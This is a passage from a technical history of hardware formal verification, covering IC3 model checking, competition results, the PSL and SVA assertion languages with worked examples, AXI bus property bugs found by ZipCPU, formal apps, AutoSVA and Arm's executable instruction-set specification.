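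In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley compares IC3 to a person who proves a series of small lemmas, "albeit a particularly industrious one". A typical run on a nontrivial problem makes tens of thousands of solver queries and produces hundreds or thousands of lemmas. Bradley concedes that bounded model checking often finds bugs faster, but reports that IC3 has found deep bugs in industry that other formal methods could not find.

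### When the search stalls

Before a search, tools discard registers that cannot affect the property. They start from the signals in the property, add the registers that feed them, then add the registers that feed those, until they find no more. The collected set is called the cone of influence. In Biere and colleagues' multiplier this step removed nothing, because the circuit's overflow bit depends on every other bit.

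An engineer can cut more away by hand. Suppose a large block drives the counter's input $e$, so the whole block is in the cone. The invariant does not depend on how $e$ behaves, so the engineer can disconnect the block and let $e$ take any value at any tick. A proof still covers the real design, as with the freely behaving processors in the Futurebus+ model. But a counterexample may need inputs that the block never produces. The engineer then has to reconnect part of the block or write an assumption about $e$.

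A similar trick works for memories. To show that a memory of 1,024 words returns what was last written, an engineer can model only the word at one fixed but unspecified address and let reads from other addresses return anything. With 64-bit words, this reduces the storage in the model from 65,536 bits to 74, ten for the address and 64 for the word. The proof covers every address because the address is unspecified. An engineer still has to recognise that the property concerns one word at a time.

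Lemmas take more insight. In one of Bradley's examples, $x$ and $y$ start at 1, and each step adds 1 to $x$ and the old $x$ to $y$. The property $y \ge 1$ is not inductive, since a step from $x = -1$ and $y = 1$ would give $y = 0$. The lemma $x \ge 0$ is inductive, and $y \ge 1$ can be proved with it. If each step adds $y$ to $x$ instead of 1, neither condition is inductive alone, and the two have to be proved together.

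IC3 finds such lemmas itself when a few clauses can express them. But if a proof needs the fact that a stored parity bit matches a 32-bit word, expressing it over those 33 bits takes $2^{32}$ clauses, one for each wrong combination. An engineer can write it in one line and give it to the tool as a lemma to prove first. This kind of work can take a very long time, as Intel's engineers found on the Pentium 4.

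Teams often settle for a bounded result. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes deep but incomplete searches as common industrial practice. How useful this is depends on the design. For example, a search to depth 50 can't find an overflow in a buffer that takes 64 ticks to fill.

### The Hardware Model Checking Competition

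Researchers have compared their tools in this competition since 2007, with some gaps. Each tool gets an hour per problem on a 16-core machine. The problems are public and include processor cores, equivalence checks and translated software, so the results are only a rough guide to how commercial tools perform on commercial designs.

The 2024 edition made certificates mandatory in the bit-level track, where designs consist of single bits. For a failed property, the tool must provide a run that a simulator can replay, and for a proof, it must provide a circuit with an inductive invariant, which a separate program checks. Froleyks and colleagues report that 44 of 1,536 certificates were wrong, including eight counterexamples to properties that other tools had proved.

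They also ran the 2024 winner, rIC3, against the 2020 winner, ABC, on the 2020 hardware. rIC3 solved 297 of the 324 problems from 2020, and ABC solved 261. Of the 319 problems from 2024, rIC3 solved 243 and ABC solved 227. Progress was steady, but over four years it reduced the number of unsolved 2024 problems by only about a sixth.

HWMCC (2024) and Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, give the best results in each track.

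| Track | Best tool in 2024 | Best tool in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bits, bad state unreachable | 248 of 319 | 274 of 330 |
| Single bits, something eventually happens | Not held | 220 of 264 |
| Whole words | 249 of 319 | 267 of 330 |
| Whole words, with memories | 200 of 321 | 165 of 310 |

In 2025, 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level problems were not solved by any tool. These shares overstate how hard an average problem is, because the organisers first removed every problem that all the tools could solve within ten seconds. The selection also changes every year, which probably explains the lower score for memories. AVR, the 2024 winner of that track, solved only 114 problems in 2025.

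Faster computers make little difference. On the 2024 problems, rIC3 solved only five more on the competition's 4.5-gigahertz machines than on the 2.1-gigahertz machines from 2020. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *EvolveGen*, found a likely reason. When they ran another tool, Pono, on the same set, most problems were either solved in under 100 seconds or still unsolved after an hour. So an engineer whose proof has been running all afternoon will usually do better to look for a lemma than to wait.

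## 2000 to 2012: standard assertion languages and shared protocol properties

All of these engines need a property as input, and in the 1990s engineers usually wrote properties in temporal logic. IBM's engineers used CTL, the branching-time logic with the operators $AG$, $AF$ and $EF$. Doulos' *The Development of PSL/Sugar* recounts that non-specialists found CTL hard to read and write, so IBM added a layer of friendlier syntax on top of it, called Sugar.

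Semiconductor Engineering gives this example in PSL, the language that grew out of Sugar:

`assert (always req -> next (ack until grant)) @clk`

After a request, `ack` must be 1 from the next clock tick until a grant arrives. With only the basic operators of CTL, the same requirement is

$$AG(\mathit{req} \rightarrow AX\,\neg E[\neg \mathit{grant}\ U\ (\neg \mathit{ack} \wedge \neg \mathit{grant})]).$$

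$AX$ means "in every possible next state", and $E[p\ U\ q]$ means that on at least one run, $p$ holds until $q$ does. So after a request, there must be no run on which `ack` drops before the first grant. The two versions mean the same thing, but a reader of the second has to work through four negations.

### Four company languages and two standards

Other companies had their own languages, including ForSpec at Intel, CBV at Motorola and e at the tool maker Verisity. Design And Reuse's *Intel pushes assertion language as EDA standard* describes growing concern about a "Tower of Babel" of incompatible languages. A chip maker that bought a block from another company might not have had a tool that could read the block's properties.

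Accellera, an industry consortium that sets standards for design tools, considered these four languages and chose Sugar. According to Globes' *Accellera EDA standards organization approves IBM's PSL 1.01 as official standard*, more than 40 people from over 20 companies helped turn it into the Property Specification Language (PSL).

On 29 May 2003 Accellera announced that it had approved PSL and SystemVerilog, which includes a second assertion language, SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA). Havlicek and Wolfsthal's *PSL and SVA* traces SVA to Motorola's CBV, Synopsys' OVA and PSL. The effort to find one standard had produced two, but a committee aligned their meanings, so an engineer who knows one mainly has to learn the other's syntax. PSL works with several hardware languages. Because SVA is part of SystemVerilog, designers can write assertions in the same file as the RTL, while they still remember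 what they expected each signal to do.

SVA leaves out part of temporal logic. Each of its formulas describes a single run, which is also what a simulator produces. The Futurebus+ requirement $AG\,EF\,\text{p.readable}$, that a cache can still obtain access from any reachable state, depends on which other runs are possible, so SVA can't express it and no single simulation can refute it. PSL has an optional extension for such formulas, though Havlicek and Wolfsthal thought most engineers would not need it.

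### Reading an assertion

In SVA, the requirement "a request is granted within one to four cycles" becomes:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) req |-> ##[1:4] gnt);`

`@(posedge clk)` makes the tool read the signals at each rising edge of the clock. `disable iff (!rst_n)` cancels the check during a reset, when `rst_n` is 0. The arrow `|->` is an implication, meaning that whenever the left side is true, the right side must follow. `##[1:4]` means "after one to four ticks". The arrow `|=>`, used for the running-total block in the first section, starts checking the right side one tick later than `|->` does.

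Sutherland HDL (2015), a training company, shows a similar check in plain Verilog, the language that SystemVerilog extends. The check takes about sixteen lines. One process counts ticks, another waits for the acknowledgement, and each has code to stop the other.

Here are three short runs of a design with this assertion.

| Run | Signal | Tick 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
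| A | `req` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| | `gnt` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| B | `req` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails at tick 5 |
| | `gnt` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| C | `req` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes vacuously |
| | `gnt` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

In runs A and B the request comes at tick 1, so a grant must come at tick 2, 3, 4 or 5. Run A has a grant at tick 4, but run B's grant at tick 6 is too late. Run C has no request, so there is nothing to check. Its grant at tick 3 makes no difference, because the assertion doesn't forbid unrequested grants.

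The assertion also doesn't check that each request gets its own grant. Each request starts a separate check, and a single grant can satisfy several of them. If requests arrive at ticks 1 and 2 and the only grant comes at tick 4, both checks pass. An engineer who wants one grant per request has to add a counter.

The left and right sides can be longer patterns, which SVA calls sequences. In `req ##1 !req ##1 gnt`, for example, three conditions hold at three successive ticks, and `gnt[->1]` covers the time up to and including the next grant. A sequence can also store a value for later. Havlicek and Wolfsthal give the example

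`(a, v = e1) |=> b[->1] |-> (e2 == v)`

When `a` is 1, the tool saves the value of `e1` in `v`. At the first later tick when `b` is 1, `e2` must equal the saved value. An engineer can use this to require that data entering a block come out unchanged. The alternative is to build a helper circuit that remembers the data. Havlicek and Wolfsthal warn that the more such a circuit resembles a reference model of the design, the closer it comes to the design's complexity.

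### Vacuous proofs

Sutherland (2006), in *Getting Started with SystemVerilog Assertions*, explains that if the left side of an implication is never true, the right side is never tested. In a single simulation, this may only mean that the test was too short. In a proof, it means that no reachable state makes the left side true, usually because of a mistake. The engineer may have typed the wrong signal name or treated a signal as active at 0 when it is active at 1.

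A `cover` statement exposes this. It gives the tool a situation to find instead of a rule to check:

`cover property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n) req);`

The model checker must produce a run with a request in it. If it proves that there is none, the assertion is vacuous.

### Over-strong assumptions

The third common keyword, `assume`, marks an assumption, which can hide a bug if it excludes too many inputs. Take the faulty arbiter from the section on the 1980s, which gives A the bus whenever A requests it. If the engineer assumes that A and B never request the bus at the same tick, the tool proves that they never hold it together. Separate cover statements for a request by A and a request by B both succeed, so nothing looks wrong. Only a cover statement for both requests at once would fail. In the extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies both and the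 tool can prove any property.

SVA has a separate keyword, `restrict`, for deliberately narrowing a proof. Cohen advises engineers to use `assume` to define legal inputs, and `restrict` to save effort by checking only one of several legal scenarios.

Mutation depends less on foresight than cover statements, which find only the gaps that somebody thinks of. The engineer or a tool tries to break the design with one small change after another and reruns the proofs each time. If they all still pass, either no property depends on the changed logic or an assumption is hiding the damage. In a correct arbiter, deleting the tie-breaking condition from A's grant rule should make the mutual-exclusion proof fail. If it still passes, the engineer has reason to check the assumptions. Fixing `gnt` at 1 leaves the request-and-grant assertion true, which shows that the specification lacks a rule against unrequested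 grants. Some changes do no harm, so a person has to review those that left every proof passing.

Sometimes the author of a property simply picks the wrong operator. Havlicek and Wolfsthal introduce the two languages with this example, shown here in its SVA form:

`req && ack |=> (!req within gnt[->1])`

They explain that `req` must be 0 at every tick up to and including the next grant. But in both languages `within` requires only that the left pattern occur somewhere inside the right one, so the assertion passes if `req` is 0 for one tick and then 1 until the grant. The SVA operator `throughout` matches their explanation. They are both listed as contributors in Accellera's *Property Specification Language Reference Manual*, so even people who knew these languages very well could write a formula weaker than they intended.

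### One block's assumption, its neighbour's assertion

Because SVA formulas describe single runs, engineers can use the same assertion in both proof and simulation. They can still simulate a block too large to prove with its assertions switched on, so that a failure shows up in the cycle where it happens instead of thousands of cycles later in a wrong output. The simulator also checks every `assume` and reports inputs that violate it. Intel's Core i7 team likewise turned its assumptions about neighbouring units into simulation checks.

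Two teams can also share the work of a proof. The arbiter meets its deadline only if a processor keeps requesting until it gets the bus:

`req && !gnt |=> req`

The arbiter's team writes this as an assumption. The processor's team takes the same line, changes `assume` to `assert`, and proves that the processor satisfies it. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, makes a team responsible for justifying each assumption.

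The processor's proof may in turn rely on the arbiter. This circular reasoning is sound if each block's outputs depend only on earlier ticks. Both blocks behave legally just after a reset. If both have behaved legally up to some tick, each proof shows that its own block will do so at the next one, and induction covers the rest of the run. The argument fails if outputs can react within the same tick. For example, two wires that copy each other satisfy "x is 0 if y is 0" and "y is 0 if x is 0", yet both can be 1. The argument can also fail for properties that require something to happen eventually, since each block may be waiting for the other to act first.

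### The PCI and Itanium bus specifications

Such shared properties are useful for interfaces between companies' products, because many teams need the same ones. PCI, for example, was a standard for connecting expansion cards to a computer. In *Monitor-Based Formal Specification of PCI*, Shimizu, Dill and Hu (2000) specified a large part of this standard as a monitor, a small circuit that checks the bus signals and reports when a device breaks a rule. They found several bugs in the standard itself.

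Shimizu, Dill and Chou (2001), in *A Specification Methodology by a Collection of Compact Properties*, explain the style and apply it to the bus of Intel's Itanium processor. They write each rule as a condition on the previous tick that implies a condition on the current one. For example,

$$\mathrm{prev}(\mathit{trdy} \wedge \mathit{stop}) \rightarrow \mathit{stop}$$

means that if both signals were on at the last tick, `stop` must still be on now. Some rules depend on older events, such as whether a transaction is a read or a write. For these the authors add a bit that records the event, or a counter. They needed no other kind of memory, and an engineer can write all of it in Verilog without learning temporal logic.

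Each rule may restrict the outputs of only one device, so when a rule is broken, it is clear which device is at fault. This restriction also separates assertions from assumptions. To verify a device, engineers must prove the rules about its own outputs and may assume the rules about other devices' outputs.

Shimizu and colleagues check the specification before anyone uses it on a design. Suppose one rule requires `stop` to stay on after a certain event, and another requires it to go off after a different event. If both events can happen at the same tick, no next tick is legal. To find such dead ends, they run a model checker on the rules alone with the property

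$$AG(\mathit{correct} \rightarrow EX\,\mathit{correct}),$$

where $\mathit{correct}$ is true as long as nobody has broken a rule, and $EX$ means "in at least one next state". This also guards against contradictory assumptions in later proofs. They run separate checks for rules that are too weak, by testing whether the specification guarantees facts that the protocol's designers expect. Those facts have to come from someone who knows the protocol.

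The Itanium bus allows eight transactions to be in progress at once, so the researchers made eight copies of each rule and used counters to match each copy to its transaction. Writing and checking the specification took two person-months. It revealed ways for the bus to deadlock and miss data in a version of the protocol still under development, and the protocol's engineers changed it. Intel also translated the rules into a C++ checker for simulation. The specification covered only a core part of the protocol and left out, for example, the arbitration phase and the guarantee that postponed transactions eventually complete.

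### Libraries of ready-made properties

Engineers can also use properties without writing them. The Open Verification Library is a set of Verilog modules for common checks, such as "exactly one of these wires is 1", and an engineer adds a check by connecting its module to the right signals. The University of Cambridge's *Accellera Property Specification Language (PSL/Sugar) in HOL* lists both the library and a later SVA version.

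Vendors sold larger collections of checkers for whole protocols. In December 2003, 0-In Design Automation's *0-In Verification IP Portfolio Grows to Include More than 25 CheckerWare Monitors* advertised monitors for more than 25 standard interfaces, for use in both simulation and proof. Cadence's *Arm AMBA Protocols* describes SVA checkers for Arm's family of buses for connecting the parts of a chip. In a proof, the checkers constrain the inputs and check the outputs, while in simulation they only check. In *Overcoming AXI Asynchronous Bridge Verification Challenges*, Mueller, a Cadence engineer, reports that using such a library with new data checks on a bridge between two parts of a chip with separate clocks revealed a serious bug that earlier methods had missed.

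A mistake in a library affects all its users. *CompMon* presents an SVA monitor for an interface standard. The monitor's developers linked each check to the sentence of the standard that it implements, and used formal verification on the monitor itself.

### AXI properties on vendors' example designs

The best public record of what a shared library can find comes from a few years later. Dan Gisselquist, who designs circuits for FPGAs (chips that customers configure after manufacture), writes about his proofs on the blog ZipCPU. In December 2018 he published properties there for AXI-lite, the simplest version of Arm's AXI bus (ZipCPU, 2018).

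On this bus a master, such as a processor, sends requests, and a peripheral answers them. Addresses, data and responses travel on five separate channels. On each channel, the sender sets a "valid" signal when it has something to send, and the receiver sets a "ready" signal when it can accept it. The transfer happens at a tick when both are 1. A sender that is still waiting must not change its mind:

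`awvalid && !awready |=> awvalid && $stable(awaddr)`

This line covers the address of a write. It is an assumption in a proof about a peripheral and an assertion in a proof about a master. Gisselquist's files for the two cases are almost the same, except that assumptions and assertions are swapped.

AXI also requires exactly one response to every request. The properties use a counter that goes up with each accepted request and down with each accepted response. A peripheral may offer a response only when the counter is above zero, and it must answer each request within a user-set number of ticks. ZipCPU's *Building a custom yet functional AXI-lite slave* (2019) reports that attaching the properties to an existing design takes about 20 lines. Gisselquist could prove twelve of his own AXI-lite designs in under two minutes total.

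He first tried the properties on an example peripheral that design software from the FPGA maker Xilinx generates for customers. He expected the peripheral to be correct, but it failed.

1. The peripheral accepts a write and sets `bvalid` to 1 to offer its response.
2. The master isn't ready for the response and keeps `bready` at 0.
3. The peripheral accepts a second write, although it has nowhere to store another response.
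4. The master accepts the first response, `bvalid` returns to 0, and the second response never comes.

AXI has no way to cancel a request, so the master waits forever. The processor stops, and so does any debugger that uses the same bus. Reads had the same fault, and one extra condition fixed it for them. The peripheral must accept a new read request only if no earlier response is waiting or the master is taking that response on the same clock tick.

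Before fixing the code, Gisselquist added an assumption that the master is always ready for a write response, and the write failure disappeared. When he added the same assumption for reads, the tool proved the faulty peripheral correct for runs of any length. He did this only to look for other errors, and warns against it in production code. But an engineer who believed masters are always ready could have made the same assumption in good faith. A cover statement for a waiting response would have exposed the problem. In another ZipCPU post (2018), he admits that a careless assumption kept one of his own arbiters from ever being fully verified.

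ZipCPU's *Examining Xilinx's AXI demonstration core* (2019) reports three serious bugs in the example for the full AXI protocol. The peripheral could label a response with the wrong request's number, react to an end-of-data signal that wasn't valid, and lose responses when the master was slow. ZipCPU reported the bugs in May 2019, and they were still there in January 2020. By May 2021, according to ZipCPU (2021), Xilinx had repaired writes in the AXI-lite example, but reads still failed. The repair lowered the example's top speed from one write every two clock ticks to one every three.

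ZipCPU (2019) found that example designs from both major FPGA makers, and most of the other AXI designs Gisselquist examined, had faults that could hang a system. This doesn't give an error rate for AXI designs in general. ZipCPU's *The most common AXI mistake* (2019) points out that many of the designs came from forums where people post code because it doesn't work, and that some followed the vendors' faulty examples.

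According to Gisselquist, simulation missed these bugs because testbenches usually send one request, wait for the answer and then send the next. The lost-response bug appears only if a second request arrives while the first response is waiting. One forum user was sure of his design because it had passed Xilinx's own simulation-based checks, but it contained the same bug.

A failed property did not by itself prove that a design violated the standard, since Gisselquist might have misread the standard. A Xilinx engineer objected that a similar trace showed no violation, because a peripheral may answer late and the missing response might still come. Gisselquist replied that the design had reached a state it would never leave, so the response could not come.

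His properties differed from the standard in places. The AXI-lite set assumes that write data arrive at most one tick before the address and at most two ticks after it. He took these limits from a Xilinx guide and could not find them in the AXI specification. A proof that relies on them does not cover a master that follows the standard but exceeds the limits. His set for full AXI did not allow write data to arrive before the address, although the standard permits it. He added this rule to keep the properties simple, and noted that it could reject correct designs.

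The AXI-lite properties also cover only how data move, not what the data should be. A peripheral that returns zero for every read satisfies all the properties. The correct value depends on what the peripheral is for, so its own designers have to specify it.

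## 2005 to 2021: tools that generate properties from the design

Designers often write down part of what a block should do well before anyone considers proving it. They list its control registers so that programmers can use them, and they keep tables of which ports connect to which. In the 2000s, tool makers began to sell programs that turn these lists and tables into properties. Other programs generated properties from the RTL itself, to check for things that look suspicious in any design, such as a line of code that can never run.

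Vendors call these programs formal apps. According to *Webinar Report* (Goering, 2012), Mueller, the Cadence engineer who tested the AXI bridge, defined an app as a tool for one specific problem that formal methods solve more efficiently than simulation. He said an app generates its properties or includes ready-made ones, so users hardly need to know about assertions. At the same event, his colleague Joseph Hupcey said many engineers did not want to learn an assertion language.

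Mueller dated the oldest app, which checks wiring, to 2005. Hogan (2016), in *16 Formal Apps that make Formal easy for us non-Formal engineers*, named a 2007 Real Intent product for signals that pass between clocks as the first. Hogan, an investor on the board of the tool maker OneSpin, counted 16 kinds of app on sale by 2016.

### One row of a connection table

*Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies* (Ranerup and Handover) describes how ST-Ericsson checked the wiring of a mobile phone modem with about 50 blocks and 400 memories. Engineers had previously written simulations meant to make every signal between the blocks change, then worked out why some signals hadn't.

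The new method started from a spreadsheet with rows like this one:

`cpu.paddrdbg[11..2];db.paddr[11..2]`

It means that ten wires run from the block `cpu` to the block `db`, with each bit going to the bit of the same number. A script turns the row into an assertion. If both blocks sit directly inside the top level of the design, here called `dut`, the assertion is

`assert property (dut.cpu.paddrdbg[11:2] == dut.db.paddr[11:2]);`

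The port names suggest that these wires carry an address. Suppose an engineer edits the RTL by hand and swaps bits 4 and 5. When `cpu` sends address 16, which has only bit 4 set, `db` receives 32. A simulation that sends only address 48 misses the fault, because both bits are set and the address arrives unchanged. The model checker returns an address in which the two bits differ.

These proofs are easy even on a complete chip, because the assertion compares two values at the same tick and involves only a small part of the design.

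Equality does not catch every wiring fault. If a mistake inside `cpu` fixes bit 4 at 0 before it reaches the port, both ends always carry 0 and the assertion passes. ST-Ericsson's engineers therefore added cover statements for the signal's rise and fall, such as

`cover property ($rose(dut.db.paddr[4]));`

Some connections exist only in one operating mode, with a multiplexer choosing between sources. Changing the mode can make the output rise even if the correct source is stuck, so the cover statement for these connections also requires the mode to stay the same while the signal changes.

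ST-Ericsson generated some of the wiring from the same spreadsheet. Ranerup and Handover argue that the check is still useful because the generating scripts can have bugs, errors can arise where separately generated subsystems meet, and engineers sometimes change the RTL without updating the table. As with equivalence checking, though, the check misses errors in the shared source, in this case a wrong row in the table.

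For two subsystems, the scripts produced 11,600 finished assertions and another 1,100 that engineers had to edit, because the tables lacked information or the design had too many special cases. The engineers also wrote 205 constraints by hand. The checks found about 100 bugs in a new design and 40 in its successor. Writing the properties by hand had taken several person-months, while a script generated hundreds in a few seconds. Nobody on the team was an expert in formal verification. Mentor Graphics, which sold the main tool, employed Handover. The team had no direct comparison with the cost of simulation because it checked much more than it had first planned.

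Some of the work had also moved to the designers. They had to keep specifications in a form that scripts could read, and different teams had to solve the same problem in the same way. Eight subsystems contained circuits for testing their own memories. Ranerup and Handover estimate that checking the connections to these circuits would have taken eight times the effort if each subsystem had connected them differently. Consistency was the slowest improvement because it required changing established designs at several sites.

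Engineers who use apps must also diagnose failures themselves. Do, Nguyen and Luu (2026) still describe this step of connectivity checking as manual and time-consuming.

### What the other apps prove

| App | Where the properties come from | What the tool proves |
|---|---|---|
| Control registers | A register description, often in the standard IP-XACT format | Each register starts with the right value and follows its rules for reading and writing |
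| Unknown values | Registers in the RTL that have no reset | An unknown value at power-up can't spread to places where it does harm |
| Unreachable code | The lines, branches and state changes in the RTL | No run can reach a given one |
| Clock-domain crossings | The RTL and its clocks | Signals pass safely from one clock to another |
| Deadlock | A state machine in the RTL | The machine can't get stuck |

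The register app checks data values, which bus properties leave out. In ZipCPU's *Formally verifying register handling* (2020), Gisselquist tested his checks on 1,000 small changes to an AXI design. Simulation caught 641 and his properties caught another 143, but both missed 204, so he added register checks. The app can generate such checks from the register description. For example, if software writes a value to an ordinary register and nothing changes it, the next read must return that value. Hogan says this takes one or two hours instead of weeks by hand, but he gives no measurements.

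A register without a reset starts with an unknown value, either 0 or 1. A simulator marks the value X, but treats an X in the condition of an `if` statement as false, so it follows only one of the two possible branches. A formal tool considers both values. Jeremy Levitt of Siemens says in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Future For Formal Verification* that engineers can also use formal tools to find registers that work safely without a reset, and remove the reset to save power.

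After a large set of simulation tests, some lines of RTL have usually never run, and engineers can spend weeks finding out why. For each of these lines, the unreachable-code app either produces a run that reaches it, which means the tests need extending, or proves that no such run exists. In the second case, a person must decide whether the line is harmless or a mistake has made it unreachable. In an example from Hogan, a variable selects one of 47 items in an array but can hold larger numbers. A simple code checker warns about the possibility, while an app reports an error only if some run makes the variable too large.

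Clock-domain crossings break the assumption that signals have settled before every tick. A signal from a block with a different clock may change just as a register samples it, and the register can then hover between 0 and 1 for a while. Designers usually add two registers in a row to give the value time to settle. The app finds the crossing signals and checks how the design handles them. Pranav Ashar of Real Intent argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Is Set To Overtake Simulation* that engineers understand this kind of failure so well that the check follows from the failure itself, and users need to supply only constraints.

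Deadlock checking is harder to package as a standard app. Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, explains that standard apps can check a single state machine for deadlock, but that when several machines interact, the problem depends more on the particular design. Checking the network that connects the blocks of a large chip is harder still.

### AutoSVA

AutoSVA, a free tool from Princeton University, looks for deadlocks between blocks with a little help from the designer. Orenes-Vera, Manocha and colleagues (2021), in *AutoSVA*, observed that many blocks communicate by request and response, even if their signals have different names. The designer adds comments to the RTL to say which signals play which part. For the load-store unit of Ariane, an open-source processor, the first comment is

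`lsu load: lsu_req -in> lsu_res`

It means that requests come in on one interface and that the unit must answer them on another. Six more lines identify the signals, such as the ones that carry a request's number. From these seven lines AutoSVA generates several properties, including

`lsu_load_set |-> s_eventually(lsu_load_response)`

This is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. Once the unit accepts a load request, a response with the same number must follow, however long it takes. The number is fixed but unspecified, so one property covers every request. AutoSVA also generates safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening. One of these forbids a response without a request, and for it AutoSVA adds a counter much like the one in Gisselquist's AXI properties.

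With `-in>`, as here, the tool must prove that the block answers. With `-out>`, it assumes that a neighbour will.

The researchers tried AutoSVA on seven modules from Ariane and OpenPiton, a framework for chips with many processors. They wrote 110 lines of comments and obtained 236 properties. A commercial model checker proved all the properties of four modules, two of them only after the researchers fixed a new bug. In two others it found known bugs. The last module, a cache, still produced counterexamples because it needed more assumptions. In their conclusion, the researchers credit AutoSVA with proofs for all seven modules, but these results show complete proofs for only four.

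One new bug was in Ariane's memory management unit, which translates the addresses that programs use into physical addresses. When a request had a misaligned address, the unit correctly returned an error at once but also started looking up the translation. If the lookup failed, the unit sent a second response to the same request. The tool found this bug in under a second, with a five-cycle counterexample. Ariane's maintainers confirmed the bug and the fix.

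The other was a deadlock in an OpenPiton buffer. Its designers had assumed that the neighbouring block would never send more requests than the buffer could hold. This was true of the cache the buffer was built for, but not of an unfinished unit that reused the buffer. Three lines of comments were enough to expose the deadlock.

The researchers report 30 minutes of human effort for the first two modules. They had built the tool and had years of experience with formal verification, so a newcomer would probably need longer. They also had to judge some counterexamples. In one, the memory management unit never served an instruction's address because it was always busy with addresses for data. They knew a single instruction can't cause that many data lookups, so they added an assumption to exclude the case.

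### Properties that no app can supply

Apps make some formal specifications easier to produce. A company that already keeps a connection table can generate thousands of properties from it with little extra work, and many users never see an assertion. But this works only if someone has written the table, or if the app checks for something that would be an error in any design.

An app has no information about what a design is for. AutoSVA's request-and-response checks would accept a memory management unit that translated every address wrongly, as long as it answered each request once. A register app would accept a timer that ran at half speed if its registers matched their description. In DeepChip's *Raik and Hogan on formal apps, formal engines, and SNPS VC Formal* (2017), Raik Brinkmann of OneSpin defended apps as a way to package recurring tasks after an interviewer suggested they were just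 "candy-coating". He also said that apps do not verify a design's functionality and that engineers have to write assertions to do so.

Some apps try to fill this gap by deriving properties from simulations of the design. Hogan warns that if the design or the simulation is wrong, the properties may be wrong too. Ashar adds that this method can produce too many low-quality assertions.

Some apps are also slow. Hogan reports that checking how a chip turns parts of itself on and off can take weeks or months on a large design, because the tool has to analyze the whole chip.

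### Darbari's objection and the vendors' reply

Ashish Darbari, who founded the formal verification company Axiomise, told SemiWiki in 2021 that apps had "changed the game" and that he knew of no chip company without them. But he said many companies used formal tools only for apps and left most functional verification to simulation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*, he says surveys count how many projects use formal verification but don't measure how much it helps find or avoid bugs. Murphy, after talking to Darbari, estimates that apps make up about half of reported use and says the benefit falls well short of what formal methods could provide.

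Darbari sells training, consulting and verification services to companies that want to go beyond apps, so he gains if they accept this argument. Murphy calls the evidence anecdotal. Darbari also claims that timely and correct use of formal methods could prevent all respins caused by functional flaws. Intel's Core i7 project makes this hard to believe, because three of the five bugs that escaped its proofs came from incorrect specifications.

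His point about the surveys is stronger. Siemens' survey counts a project as a user whether it proves a few properties of one block or most of a processor. Apps should not inflate the figure for property checking, though, because Siemens' *Part 9* explains that the survey separates the two.

Vendors reply that apps introduce engineers to formal verification. Siemens' *Do Formal Apps Help D&V Engineers Cross the Chasm* (2015) describes an Oracle team that began with connectivity and register apps, moved on to property checking and found 79 bugs with formal verification. According to an Oracle poster on the same project, *The Future of Formal Model Checking is NOW!*, the team had not used formal methods before and spent seven person-months on the work. Hupcey, who had by then moved from Cadence to Mentor, presented the case as conclusive, but it is one successful project that a vendor chose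 to publicise.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Confusion*, Normando Montecillo of Broadcom says he "failed miserably" to get his own designers to use model checking on their finished designs, since many refused because they lacked the time to learn it. Broadcom found it more efficient to give the work to a dedicated team. On the same panel, Roger Sabbagh of Huawei said that anyone in a design team could run a connectivity check, but proving a design free of deadlock took someone who works with formal methods every day.

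## 2011 to 2026: instruction sets as machine-readable specifications

No software can work out what a processor should do, but its intended behavior is usually written down because programmers outside the company need it. The manual defines the instruction-set architecture (ISA), the interface between hardware and software that specifies what each instruction does. Ploix counts 5,252 manual pages for Intel, 11,952 for Arm's 64-bit architecture and 958 for RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may implement.

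Anyone who wanted to use such a manual in a proof had to translate the relevant parts into a formal language by hand. Writers of simulators and tests wrote their own versions, and a correction to one version didn't necessarily reach the others. Around 2011 Arm, which designs processors and licenses the designs to chip makers, began to turn its manual into a specification that a computer could run. Alastair Reid led the work.

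### One instruction in English and in code

*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) uses Arm's compare instruction as an example. The instruction subtracts one register from another, discards the difference and records in four one-bit flags whether the difference was negative (N) or zero (Z) and whether the subtraction produced a carry (C) or overflowed (V). A later instruction can branch on these flags.

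This description leaves a question open. Subtraction on paper involves borrowing, not carrying, and processor families disagree about what the carry flag should then hold. After a borrow, Intel's processors set it to 1 and Arm's set it to 0. Two lines of pseudocode in Arm's manual settle the matter:

`(result, nzcv) = AddWithCarry(R[n], NOT(shifted), '1');`

`PSTATE.<N,Z,C,V> = nzcv;`

`R[n]` is the first register, and `shifted` is the second after an optional shift. Inverting all the bits of a number and adding 1 gives its negative, so this sum is `R[n]` minus `shifted`. C becomes 1 if the sum is too large for an unsigned number of the register's width, and V becomes 1 if the sum doesn't fit in a signed number of that width. Here are three comparisons with four-bit registers, which hold signed numbers from −8 to 7.

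| Comparison | Sum | Result | N | Z | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with 5 | 0101 + 1010 + 1 | 0000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 with 5 | 0011 + 1010 + 1 | 1110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 with −2 | 0111 + 0001 + 1 | 1001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the difference is 9, which doesn't fit, so the result looks negative even though 7 is larger than −2. To determine whether the first number is smaller, a program therefore has to test whether N and V differ.

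Another line of the pseudocode is `if n == 15 || m == 15 then UNPREDICTABLE;`. `UNPREDICTABLE` means the processor may do almost anything except hang or exceed the running program's privileges. In Arm's microcontroller architecture, the instruction is also unpredictable if `m` is 13. A proof about microcontroller code may therefore be wrong if it relies on the manual for phone processors.

### Five years of cleaning up

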